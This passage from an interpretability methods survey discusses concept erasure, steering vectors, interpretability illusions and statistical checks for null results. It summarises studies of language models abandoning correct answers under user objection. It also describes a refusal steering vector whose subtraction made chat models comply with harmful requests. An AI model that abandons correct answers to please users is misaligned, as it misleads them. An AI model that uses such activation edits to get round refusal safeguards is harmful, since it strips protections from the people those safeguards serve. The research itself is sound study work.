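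The result is stranger because the layer was the model's last. Only a final rescaling and the output step, which is usually linear, came after it. Either the model recovered parity from something nonlinear, such as the length of the activation, or the probe missed a remaining linear signal. A nonlinear probe could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

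An ideal erasure would be complete, removing all of the property, and selective, changing nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, using separate validation probes trained on unedited activations from different sentences.

They worked with BERT on subject-verb agreement. The target was the number of the subject, and the property that should have stayed the same was the number of the noun just before the verb. They compared each validation probe's output with the ideal output. The distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the differences between them. For an edit that removes a property with k possible values,

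completeness = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] × (distance from an even split)

After a perfect removal, the probe should assign singular and plural a probability of 50% each. If it still assigns plural 90%, the distance from 50% is 0.4, and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the change in the probe's output for the other property to the largest possible change.

Canby and colleagues also tested counterfactual edits, which try to replace one value of the property with another, such as singular with plural. For these edits, completeness is 1 minus the distance from complete certainty in the new value. The table gives scores for BERT's last layer, with each method set to the strength that gave the best balance:

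| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Linear reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear reversal | 0.89 | 0.40 |

RLACE searches for a small set of directions whose removal leaves linear probes unable to predict the property. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves each activation to the other side of the probes' decision boundaries. FGSM changes the activation in whatever way most increases a nonlinear probe's confidence in the property's new value.

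Stronger edits tended to be more complete but less selective. A weak edit that leaves half of the property in place may fail to show that the model relies on the property, while a strong one may damage behaviour that never depended on it. No method did well at every layer. The nonlinear reversals had the best balance of completeness and selectivity in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep had the best balance in layers 10 to 12.

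AlterRep also had the largest effect on behaviour. At most strengths it lowered BERT's accuracy on agreement from 98.6% to nearly zero, so BERT consistently chose the wrong verb. This is better evidence that BERT relies on grammatical number than a fall to 50% would be, because general damage would be unlikely to produce the wrong answer so consistently.

The low completeness of INLP and RLACE partly reflects how Canby and colleagues measured it. No ordinary English sentence has a subject with its number erased, so the validation probes were never trained on such activations and may have given confident answers that the activations didn't support. Training a new probe on the edited activations, as *Refit the Probe* recommends, avoids this problem. The new probe tests whether the subject's number can still be recovered, while a fixed validation probe tests whether the activation still looks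 singular or plural.

Canby and colleagues present their results as a reply to Kumar and colleagues, whose evidence of failure came from methods that remove a property. They argue that counterfactual edits avoid the worst of the problem. Their results support this for completeness, but the removal methods were slightly more selective than AlterRep, a counterfactual method. They also measured selectivity using only one other property, so a high score doesn't rule out damage to the rest of the activation.

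### Properties that survive in nonlinear form

A model can still use a property when every linear probe for it fails, if its later layers can combine several entries, as in the example of the two random bits. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe a small network that learned to do this. They trained it while repeatedly deleting the direction that encoded an unwanted feature, recalculating it as the network changed. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the feature and 65.2% without it.

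When the direction was recalculated at least every ten steps, linear probes explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variance, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network's accuracy after a new erasure was 80%, far above the maximum possible without the feature, so it was using something that linear probes couldn't detect. When the direction was recalculated every 20 steps or less often, the network kept rebuilding a linear code, and a new erasure reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

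Training rewarded this network for getting around the erasure, whereas a finished model can't adapt when a researcher edits it, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary models often encode properties in ways that linear probes miss. The nonlinear code was already readable just after the first erasure, but the later layer had to learn to use it. When only a linear output step followed the erasure, accuracy fell to 50%, even though a nonlinear probe could still explain 93% of the feature's variance. A model can therefore use information that survives erasure only if its later layers can read it.

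Fel and colleagues also found that information about a property survived erasure in DINOv2, a large image model. They trained it to identify birds while using LEACE at layer 9 to erase information about the background. After training, a new linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.59 at that layer, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes could read the background again within two layers. Activations for different backgrounds still differed in how they varied around their averages, which LEACE doesn't equalise.

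Researchers have developed nonlinear erasers, but these have drawbacks. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes a property steadily harder to recover as it keeps fewer dimensions, but it also loses more of the other information. *MANCE* (2026) notes that another method, Obliviator, may return a vector with a different number of entries from the original, which a researcher can't put straight back into the model. *LEACE* conjectures that hiding a property from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

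### Weak directions for giving in to users

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied why language models abandon correct answers when a user objects. For each model, they averaged the difference between its activations before it switched to a wrong answer and its activations before it held firm on the same question. They called the resulting direction usable only if it predicted the outcome on held-out questions with an AUROC of at least 0.70.

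They then deleted the direction at every layer in three of the models:

| Model | AUROC | Correct answers abandoned for wrong ones | Change after deletion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Deleting the strongest direction prevented about a quarter of the switches to a wrong answer. Deleting the two weaker directions had no detectable effect, even though one of them, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, had predicted the outcome better than directions fitted to shuffled labels. A researcher who checked only for statistical significance would have reported that direction as a discovery.

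Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction matters, but three models are too few to establish that. The null result is also stronger for Llama than for Qwen2.5-1.5B, because only Llama's interval excludes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. As a positive control, they used a direction that distinguished conversations with an objection from those without, and it had a perfect AUROC in every model. This shows that they could find a direction that was there, but not that deleting one would have revealed a model's reliance on it.

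They also didn't train new probes after the deletions. A direction with an AUROC of 0.632 may capture only a small part of what determines whether the model gives in, and deleting it would leave the rest. The null results are therefore evidence about those directions, but only weak evidence about whether the models represent and use an inclination to give in.

### Claims about directions and claims about properties

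The same experiment can support a strong claim about the directions it deleted and a much weaker one about the property:

| Result | Conclusion about the deleted directions | Conclusion about the property |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drops more than after random deletion | The model relies on something they carry at this layer | The model relies on the property if the edit spared other information that the behaviour needs |
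| No drop, and new linear probes fail | The model doesn't need them for this behaviour | The model doesn't need a linear encoding of the property at this layer |
| No drop, but a new probe succeeds | The model doesn't need them for this behaviour | Almost none |

A drop in performance needs a random control to count as evidence, but the control can't show which of the deleted information mattered. In the gender example, erasing the probe's direction would damage the sentiment classifier more than erasing most random directions, because the probe's direction also contains sentiment information. Calculating the edit from data in which the property is independent of its likely correlates makes it less likely that a drop will be attributed to the wrong property. Checking for a specific pattern of errors, such as BERT replacing "and" with a verb, also helps.

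A null result is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the property if nonlinear probes, as well as linear ones, fail to recover it, because the model then has fewer ways to use it later. If the property was erased in the middle of the network, researchers also need to probe the later layers, which may have restored it before the model produced its answer. Even if every probe fails, the result applies only from the erased layer onwards. For example, BERT could have used a phrase boundary in layer 6 to work out a word's grammatical role and then kept only the role. Erasing the boundary after that layer would not reveal that earlier use.

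## What does steering show when it works, and when it fails?

If steering with a vector for plural subjects makes a model write "are" after a singular subject, that does not by itself show that the model normally uses that direction to choose its verbs.

A successful steering experiment is almost conclusive evidence that the direction can produce the behaviour in the contexts tested, but much weaker evidence that the model normally produces the behaviour this way. Chance or a bad measurement can cause a false positive for either claim. The claim about normal use can also be wrong because the edited activation affected the output by a route the model doesn't normally use.

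### An edit that works by the wrong route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a tiny network. The network takes a number x, computes the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and combines the three entries using the weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. Only the third entry carries x to the output. The first entry varies with x but has no effect on the output because its weight is 0. The second entry is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

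The inputs 1 and −1 give the activations (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1). Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, but sets the activation's value along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 to the value it has when the input is −1:

value along v when x = 1: 1/√2

value along v when x = −1: −1/√2

change to the activation: −√2 · v = (−1, −1, 0)

patched activation: (1, 0, 1) + (−1, −1, 0) = (0, −1, 1)

output: 0·0 + 2·(−1) + 1·1 = −1

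The output flips from 1 to −1, exactly as if the input had changed, although the third entry is still 1. Patching other directions gives these results:

| Direction patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| v, which combines the first and second | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| Third entry | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

Makelov and colleagues call the first entry causally disconnected and the second dormant. Patching either one alone does not change the output, but v correlates with the input because of the first and affects the output because of the second. They call this an interpretability illusion because patching v has the same effect on the output as patching the third entry.

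### The same effect in GPT-2

They then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. To copy the right name, the name movers need information about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write it to the last position, and the name movers read it in later layers.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the order of the names. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it makes the model answer as if the names had appeared in the other order. The researchers searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the 3,072 neurons of layer 8's feed-forward block, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The block's output has only 768 dimensions, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations can't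 affect the output.

They tested each direction on new names and sentences, then removed its disconnected part and tested what remained. For the residual stream, they defined the disconnected part as whatever the three name mover heads couldn't read.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction among the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
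| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% in the logit difference means that the model favoured the wrong name on average. In the residual stream, replacing the activation along only one direction worked about as well as replacing the whole activation, with or without the direction's disconnected part. Replacing the neurons' activations along one direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but replacing all of their activations, including the part along that direction, slightly increased it.

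The neurons might contain two signals that normally cancel, like the cancelling paths described earlier. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely. By their argument, similar directions should exist in every feed-forward block between two communicating components, so all of those blocks would need to contain cancelling signals. They also replaced the block's weights with random numbers, which hold no learned information about the order of names, and found a direction with an even larger effect. The search can therefore find an effective direction even when the block has learned no such signal.

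In the larger GPT-2 XL, changing the activation along certain directions altered the facts the model gave, such as making it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Once again, replacing the whole neuron activation did almost nothing. This may explain why a well-known method for editing facts also works in layers that don't seem to store them.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, showed that removing the disconnected part can also make a genuine direction look illusory. In the tiny network, the third entry is the genuine route. Its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and a remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculated that patching with only the remaining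 part keeps 20% of the effect.

This figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. The same calculation for the illusory direction v gives 40%, so the test would rate v as more genuine. Rescaling the remaining part to length 1 leaves both directions at 100%. The test therefore fails in this network either way, and the objection is correct. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the labels are artificial here, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer can make v the genuine direction. But their case about GPT-2 also rests on the null result from replacing all the neurons and on the search that succeeded with random weights.

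Wu and colleagues also argued that switching only 4.2% of answers means that DAS failed to find any structure. When they repeated the experiment, DAS switched about 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream, but only 4% when applied to the neurons. They noted that a large percentage fall in logit difference can mean very little. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component rarely switches an answer, and that three components with an effect this large would. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a positive result. If the measure is switched answers, DAS gave an appropriate null result for the neurons.

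The criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer, so these successes are poor evidence about directions fitted to many examples.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as part of how a network arranges its activations. This view is reasonable if the claim is that a direction can influence the output, but it doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction.

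### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knew which pathway a successful edit had used in a real model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting pathways themselves. They added sets of 24 units to four language models with up to seven billion parameters and made sure that none of the units was active on any test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then repeated successful edits with the planted pathways switched off to find out whether the edits depended on them.

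They trained DAS on the altered models for subject-verb agreement and for choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". In three of the four designs, the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range of activity. These pathways were mainly responsible for 81–100% of DAS's successes on pronouns. On agreement, they were mainly responsible for at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 17–76% in the larger models.

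In GPT-2, DAS changed 87–91% of the pronouns in held-out examples, mostly through the planted pathways. A high success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that an edit works through the pathways the model normally uses, although Wu and colleagues had treated it as a reason for confidence.

Planted pathways show what DAS can exploit, but not how often models naturally contain such pathways. Liu and Chen therefore also tested unaltered models. After each successful edit, they kept later neurons within the ranges seen on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. For any standard method, including steering with the difference between two class averages, the loss exceeded the size of a typical preference in at most 0.8% of successful edits, depending on the model and task.

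The positive control used edits that had worked only because of planted pathways. The same test detected 80–94% of these edits when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual. The result for unaltered models is therefore good evidence that standard edits rarely depend on out-of-range neurons, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unusual combinations of values.

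The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions in this model, 49 of the 154 successes on agreement depended heavily on out-of-range activity. This is a reason to be especially suspicious when a search succeeds after researchers have excluded the directions most likely to be genuine.

### How a refusal vector takes effect

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced what a steering vector for refusal does inside three chat models with two to eight billion parameters. They calculated the vector by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Adding it at every token made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. They then compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text to estimate how much each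 connection between components contributed to the change.

About 10% of the connections reproduced 85% of the vector's effect on the model's preferred next token, and the remaining connections reproduced almost none of it. In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues also trained refusal vectors by two other methods. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction). Yet their circuits overlapped by about 90%, and a circuit found with one vector worked for the others. Random circuits of twice the size reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

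Steering barely depended on changes in where the attention heads attend. When the researchers fixed the attention weights at their unsteered values, steering became 8.83% less effective on average. Fixing the content that the heads move between positions made it 64% less effective.

Researchers could set 85–96% of a steering vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. But removing about 40% of the entries at random also made little difference, so the vector is highly redundant. A small set of entries may be enough, but other sets may work too.

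Cheng and colleagues explain in some detail how the added vector causes refusal, but they don't show that the models use the same connections when they refuse harmful requests without steering. A researcher could test that by ablating the circuit in an unsteered model and checking whether it stops refusing. Tracing a vector for an unrelated behaviour, such as politeness, would also help, because any vector added at that layer might act through many of the same connections. And since such different vectors can all produce refusal, the success of one doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

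### Reasons for a null result

Steering can fail for many reasons even when the model relies on the property:

- The researcher may steer at the wrong layer, before later layers can read the change or after the model has already used the property.
- The push may be too weak to matter, or so strong that the text becomes incoherent.
- The vector may represent something else that differed between the training examples.
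- The model may encode the property nonlinearly, so that no fixed vector changes it.
- The right direction may depend on the context.
- The model may go off course at first and then correct itself.

### Predicting where steering works

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to predict steering failures by applying a model's final step at each layer (the logit lens) and measuring how often this gave the right answer. The steering vector was the average activation for prompts with a chosen answer minus the average for other prompts. A vector succeeded if it raised the probability of the chosen answer.

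The experiment used 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers. In all five models, sets on which the logit lens had a higher best accuracy tended to have larger maximum steering effects, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. For continents, the best accuracy was about 70%, and steering raised the chosen answer's probability by 77 percentage points in Llama-8B. For properties related to whether a number is odd or even, accuracy stayed below 5% and steering typically added less than one point. The correlation was only 0.18 for sets that differed in format and number of answers.

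Researchers often steer in the middle of a network, but this can give misleading results. On five larger sets of prompts, such as arithmetic and capital cities, the logit lens never gave the right answer in the first 16 layers of Gemma-2-2B, and steering in the middle layer had little or no effect. Yet a nonlinear probe could recover more than 70% of the answers there. Steering prompts about London towards "Paris" also failed in the middle layer but worked at layer 22. In a small Llama model, however, a refusal vector did work in the middle layer.

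Billa concludes that simple steering fails when the information is present but not yet in a form the output step can read, and that no steering method can work if even the nonlinear probe fails. The second conclusion is too strong because, as described earlier, Nadaf steered models to the right answer in several cases where every decoder had failed.

These results also suggest that choosing the layer where steering works best can make a success less informative about whether the model uses the steered direction. Close to the output, a vector that points towards the word "Paris" will raise the probability of "Paris" whether or not the model normally uses that vector. As an invented example, suppose steering at a middle layer works in 30% of cases where the model uses the direction and 5% where it doesn't, while steering at a late layer works in 95% and 80%. Success is then six times as likely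 at the middle layer when the model uses the direction as when it doesn't, but only about 1.2 times as likely at the late layer.

| Layer | Likelihood ratio if steering works | Likelihood ratio if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 6 | 0.74 |
| Late | 1.2 | 0.25 |

If steering worked at the middle layer, that would be fairly strong evidence that the model uses the direction, while a failure there would be weak evidence that it doesn't. At the late layer, a failure would be more informative than a success.

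### When one vector doesn't fit every prompt

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used Llama-2-7B-Chat to study 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Each example offered a choice between an answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations for the two answers. Such vectors often work on average but have no effect or the opposite effect on some prompts.

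Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences for individual prompts pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. For example, if the difference is (3, 0) for half of the prompts and (−1, 0) for the rest, the average is (1, 0). Adding this average encourages the behaviour in the first half of the prompts and discourages it in the second. If the two effects are equally large, they cancel out on average, even though the behaviour depends on that direction in every prompt. Reporting the effect on each prompt would reveal this.

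Steering can fail more completely when the encoding is nonlinear. In the earlier example of two random bits, the class averages are equal, so the steering vector, which is the difference between them, is zero. Adding it would do nothing, even if the model relied entirely on whether the bits differ.

Braun suggests that nonlinear encodings explain much of the unreliability. The correlations fit this explanation but don't establish it, because ambiguous examples could also make the differences inconsistent. Braun also found that vectors trained with seven prompt formats pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and their effectiveness was correlated across datasets. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from the behaviour or its examples than from the prompt format.

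### A model that corrects itself

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe steering that works at first and then partly fails. They asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while using a feature from a sparse autoencoder to steer them towards an unrelated topic. In one response, Llama-3.3-70B began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation of probability, although the steering continued throughout.

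McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of those cases, or 3.8% of the total. It never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Four smaller models each restarted and improved their answers in less than 1% of steered responses. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed cases where a model returned to the topic without saying so.

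To look for a mechanism, they searched for features that responded differently when an answer matched its question than when it belonged to another question. They found 26 and ablated them (set them to zero) during steering. Restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, a 25% reduction, and successful corrections fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features with similar activity slightly increased successful corrections, to 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. On 20 new questions, ablating the 26 features reduced successful corrections by 30–45%.

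This is good evidence that the features contribute to self-correction, but most of the behaviour remained without them. Also, about half of the features were more active when the answer did match the question. McKenzie and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found a dedicated monitoring circuit.

The model can restart its answer just from reading off-topic text, without detecting the steering itself. When the researchers gave an unsteered Llama the beginning of an off-topic answer, it tried to correct itself in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. About 95% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 50% under steering, so the steering made recovery harder.

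On-topic text also helps the model stay on topic, but this explains only part of the recovery. In another experiment, steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from an unsteered, on-topic passage, and 54.5 when it continued from a correction it had written itself. The correction may provide better context than an ordinary passage, or it may activate other mechanisms that resist the steering.

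Explicit self-correction is too rare to explain most steering failures, but it shows why researchers should examine the whole response. If they check only the final answer, they may conclude that a vector had no effect when it strongly affected the first few sentences.

### Varying the strength

Researchers can test several strengths to check whether a positive result depends on an extreme one, since strong edits are more likely to activate unused pathways. Liu and Chen trained pronoun directions on unaltered models, then applied them at up to four times their normal strength in models with planted pathways. In the three larger models, the planted pathways were mainly responsible for 31–63% of the successes for the designs that pushed neurons out of range.

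A smooth response to increasing strength does not prove that the model normally uses the steered direction. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, applying a fraction k of the patch gives the activation (1 − k, −k, 1) and the output 1 − 2k. Patching the third entry, which the network actually uses, gives the same straight line.

A null result may mean only that the steering was too weak or too strong, and testing other strengths helps rule this out. McKenzie and colleagues found that self-correction was most common at intermediate strengths, so a test at a single strength could easily have missed it. Weaker steering had little effect, which left little to correct, while stronger steering produced repetitive text from which the model seldom recovered.

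### Comparing with random vectors

Adding random vectors of the same size at the same place shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. If they change the behaviour just as often, the success isn't evidence about the chosen direction. But random vectors are too easy a control for a direction found by DAS, because the search tried many directions and kept one that works. A fairer control repeats the search where there should be nothing to find, as Makelov and colleagues did with random weights.

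Random vectors can also help to interpret a failure. If they leave the output unchanged too, the vectors may have been too small for that layer. If they change the output substantially and the chosen vector doesn't, it is less likely that the chosen vector failed because it was too small.

### Keeping activations within their normal range

Researchers can also limit an edit to values that the model produces on ordinary inputs. If the edit still has an effect, it is better evidence of what the model normally relies on, because the effect is less likely to depend on a dormant pathway. An effect that disappears under this limit is harder to interpret, as an example from Grant and colleagues shows.

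A small network has two activations for class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two for class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A positive score means class A. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to either class B activation makes the score positive. The score for (0, 0, 1, 0) then comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on all four original activations, while the score for (0, 0, 1, 1) comes from a unit the network also uses for class A.

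Moving either edited activation to the nearest point between the two class A activations gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0. Grant and colleagues interpret this as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the normal range. But this move removes both effects, including the one that used a normal unit, and the midpoint between two ordinary activations isn't necessarily an ordinary activation.

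Measuring how far an edited activation lies from ordinary ones is also unreliable. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, flags an activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the average, which accounts for how much activations vary in each direction, is more than 2. This distance grows with the number of dimensions. If activations followed a normal distribution, a typical one with 64 entries would be about 8 from the average, so a fixed threshold of 2 would flag almost all of them.

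Liu and Chen found that Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results. Distance to the nearest ordinary activation was worse than chance at identifying pronoun edits that worked through planted pathways (AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46), because those edits tended to be closer to ordinary activations than the genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer with a small push, while the normal route often needs a larger one.

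The same limits can cause a null result by shrinking the edit. Before concluding that a direction has no effect, a researcher should check how much of the intended change remained, and whether substituting an ordinary activation with the opposite value at that layer would have changed the output.

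## What checks must a result pass before it counts?

An invalid test can look like a null result, because both show no change in behaviour. If the edit was never applied to the network, or the measure couldn't have detected its effect, the outcome would have been the same whether or not the model relied on the component. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the result is not evidence for or against reliance.

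### Did the intervention take effect?

A researcher can first read the edited activation back from the network to confirm that it has the intended value, then check that later activations changed too. The researcher must also check that the behavioural measure could have changed.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of claims about how language models explain themselves, describes an edit that was too weak for its measure to detect. The models always wrote their most probable next token, so the edit could change their text only if it made a different token the most probable. In Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 measured effects were exactly zero, and in Qwen3-8B, 2,975 of 2,988 were. The paper attributes the resulting interval of 0 to 0 to the measure's limited resolution, although it looks like an extremely precise null result. Huang used log-probabilities because they are more sensitive.

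The researchers used a large edit to confirm that the intervention worked. This rules out broken code, but it doesn't show that the weaker edit was strong enough to change the text.

### Positive controls

A positive control tests whether an experiment can detect a known effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment whose positive control sometimes failed. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two layers of Pythia-160M and two of Pythia-410M, and labelled each feature with the next token most strongly associated with it. If a label is right, ablating the feature should make that token harder to predict, and should affect it more than other tokens.

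Ablation supported the labels of 45% of the 405 testable features, but only 0.5% of matched controls, which were equally active features with other labels. The positive controls were the directions to which each token's score was most sensitive. The test detected 90% of these directions in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, ablating them often had the wrong relative effect, so a feature's failure there is weak evidence against its label. Successes in Pythia-410M still count because the matched controls almost never passed.

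In Pythia-160M, 40% of the features passed. If the test detected correctly labeled features as often as it detected the control directions (90%), and had no false positives, about 44% of the labels (0.40/0.90) would be right. But the researchers chose control directions that they expected to have a strong influence, so the test may miss a larger share of the correctly labeled features. A good positive control should be about as hard to detect as the effect under study. Activating features where they were normally inactive, instead of ablating them, supported 65% of the labels across both models, so some of the failures under ablation probably came from the test rather than from wrong labels.

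### Power depends on the size of the effect

An experiment may have high power to detect a large effect and little power to detect a small one. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance on the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest change that would matter for their claim. If *d* is that effect and *s* is the standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary between repeats, a two-sided test at the 5% level has

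power ≈ Φ(d/s − 1.96)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For an effect of 0.10, power is about 91% if the standard error is 0.03, but only 24% if it is 0.08. The less precise experiment would miss a real effect of that size about three times in four.

### No flips in 60 prompts

Suppose a researcher ablates a head and the model's answer doesn't flip on any of 60 independent prompts. If the true flip rate is p, the probability of seeing no flips is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

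(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The result is therefore compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of this limit, 5% here. Getting the limit below 1% would take 299 prompts without a flip.

The calculation assumes the prompts are independent. If the 60 prompts are ten sentences with six names each, and the name makes no difference, there are only ten independent observations and the limit rises to 26%. The calculation also counts only flipped answers, so the head could still have a consistent effect on the answer's probability.

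### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the effect were exactly zero. If they wouldn't be, zero remains possible, but large effects may be possible too. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as a margin chosen in advance, and checks whether the data rule that out. The smallest effect of interest is a natural margin.

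The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one against effects at or above the margin and one against effects at or below minus the margin. Both must reject. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie entirely within the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.10 and two experiments both estimate an effect of 0.02:

| | Standard error 0.03 | Standard error 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
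| Ordinary test against zero | Not significant (p = 0.50) | Not significant (p = 0.80) |
| 90% interval | −0.03 to 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.15 |
| Larger p-value of the two one-sided tests | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| Equivalence within 0.10 | Passes | Fails |

The experiment with the larger standard error can't rule out an effect of 0.15, so its higher p-value in the ordinary test doesn't make it the stronger null result.

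With enough data, an effect can be statistically significant and still small enough to pass an equivalence test. An estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005 is clearly different from zero but well within the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials, so even a trivial effect would be significant. The paper therefore reports the smallest margin at which its result would pass the test, and readers can compare that margin with the smallest effect they care about. For the two experiments above, it would be about 0.07 and 0.15.

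In the MambaVision experiment, Kousar and Zia compared ablating a block with disturbing it by the same amount. Their 90% interval for the difference in accuracy would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 percentage points. The average ablation lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, so this null result is informative about the average block.

Researchers also have to count the units their claim is about. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) treats independently trained models as the units of observation when comparing training methods. It calculates that showing two methods to be equivalent within ±0.01, with 80% power, takes about 12 runs per method, even if the methods are identical. Similarly, testing one trained network on 10,000 prompts can give a precise result about that network, but it provides only one observation for a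 claim about how such networks usually turn out.

### Choosing the best of many components

Testing many components requires a stricter significance threshold, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For pythia-1b's 128 heads, each head needs a p-value of at most 0.05/128, or about 0.0004, to keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The Holm procedure gives the same guarantee and can detect more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/128, the next with 0.05/127, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

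The number of random controls limits how small a p-value can be. If k of N controls do at least as much damage as the real ablation, then

p = (k + 1)/(N + 1)

*Refit the Probe* used 500 random directions as controls for each comparison, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or about 0.002. That is small enough to pass a Holm correction for eight tests, but a search over 128 heads with a Bonferroni correction would need at least 2,559 controls.

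Selection also exaggerates the size of an effect. Suppose none of the 128 heads matters and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest estimate will average about 0.13. Measuring the chosen head again on new prompts, as Huang did, removes this bias. The sparse autoencoder experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of its data to train the autoencoders, 20% to label features and 20% to test the labels.

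A control can also repeat the entire search, as Makelov and colleagues did with random weights. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reruns its selection of attention heads after shuffling the labels within pairs of examples, then compares the real result with the results of those searches. If the real effect is larger, the selected heads have an unusually large effect for a search of that kind. Other heads may still have similar effects, and the comparison doesn't show what the selected heads' responses mean.

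### The dead salmon

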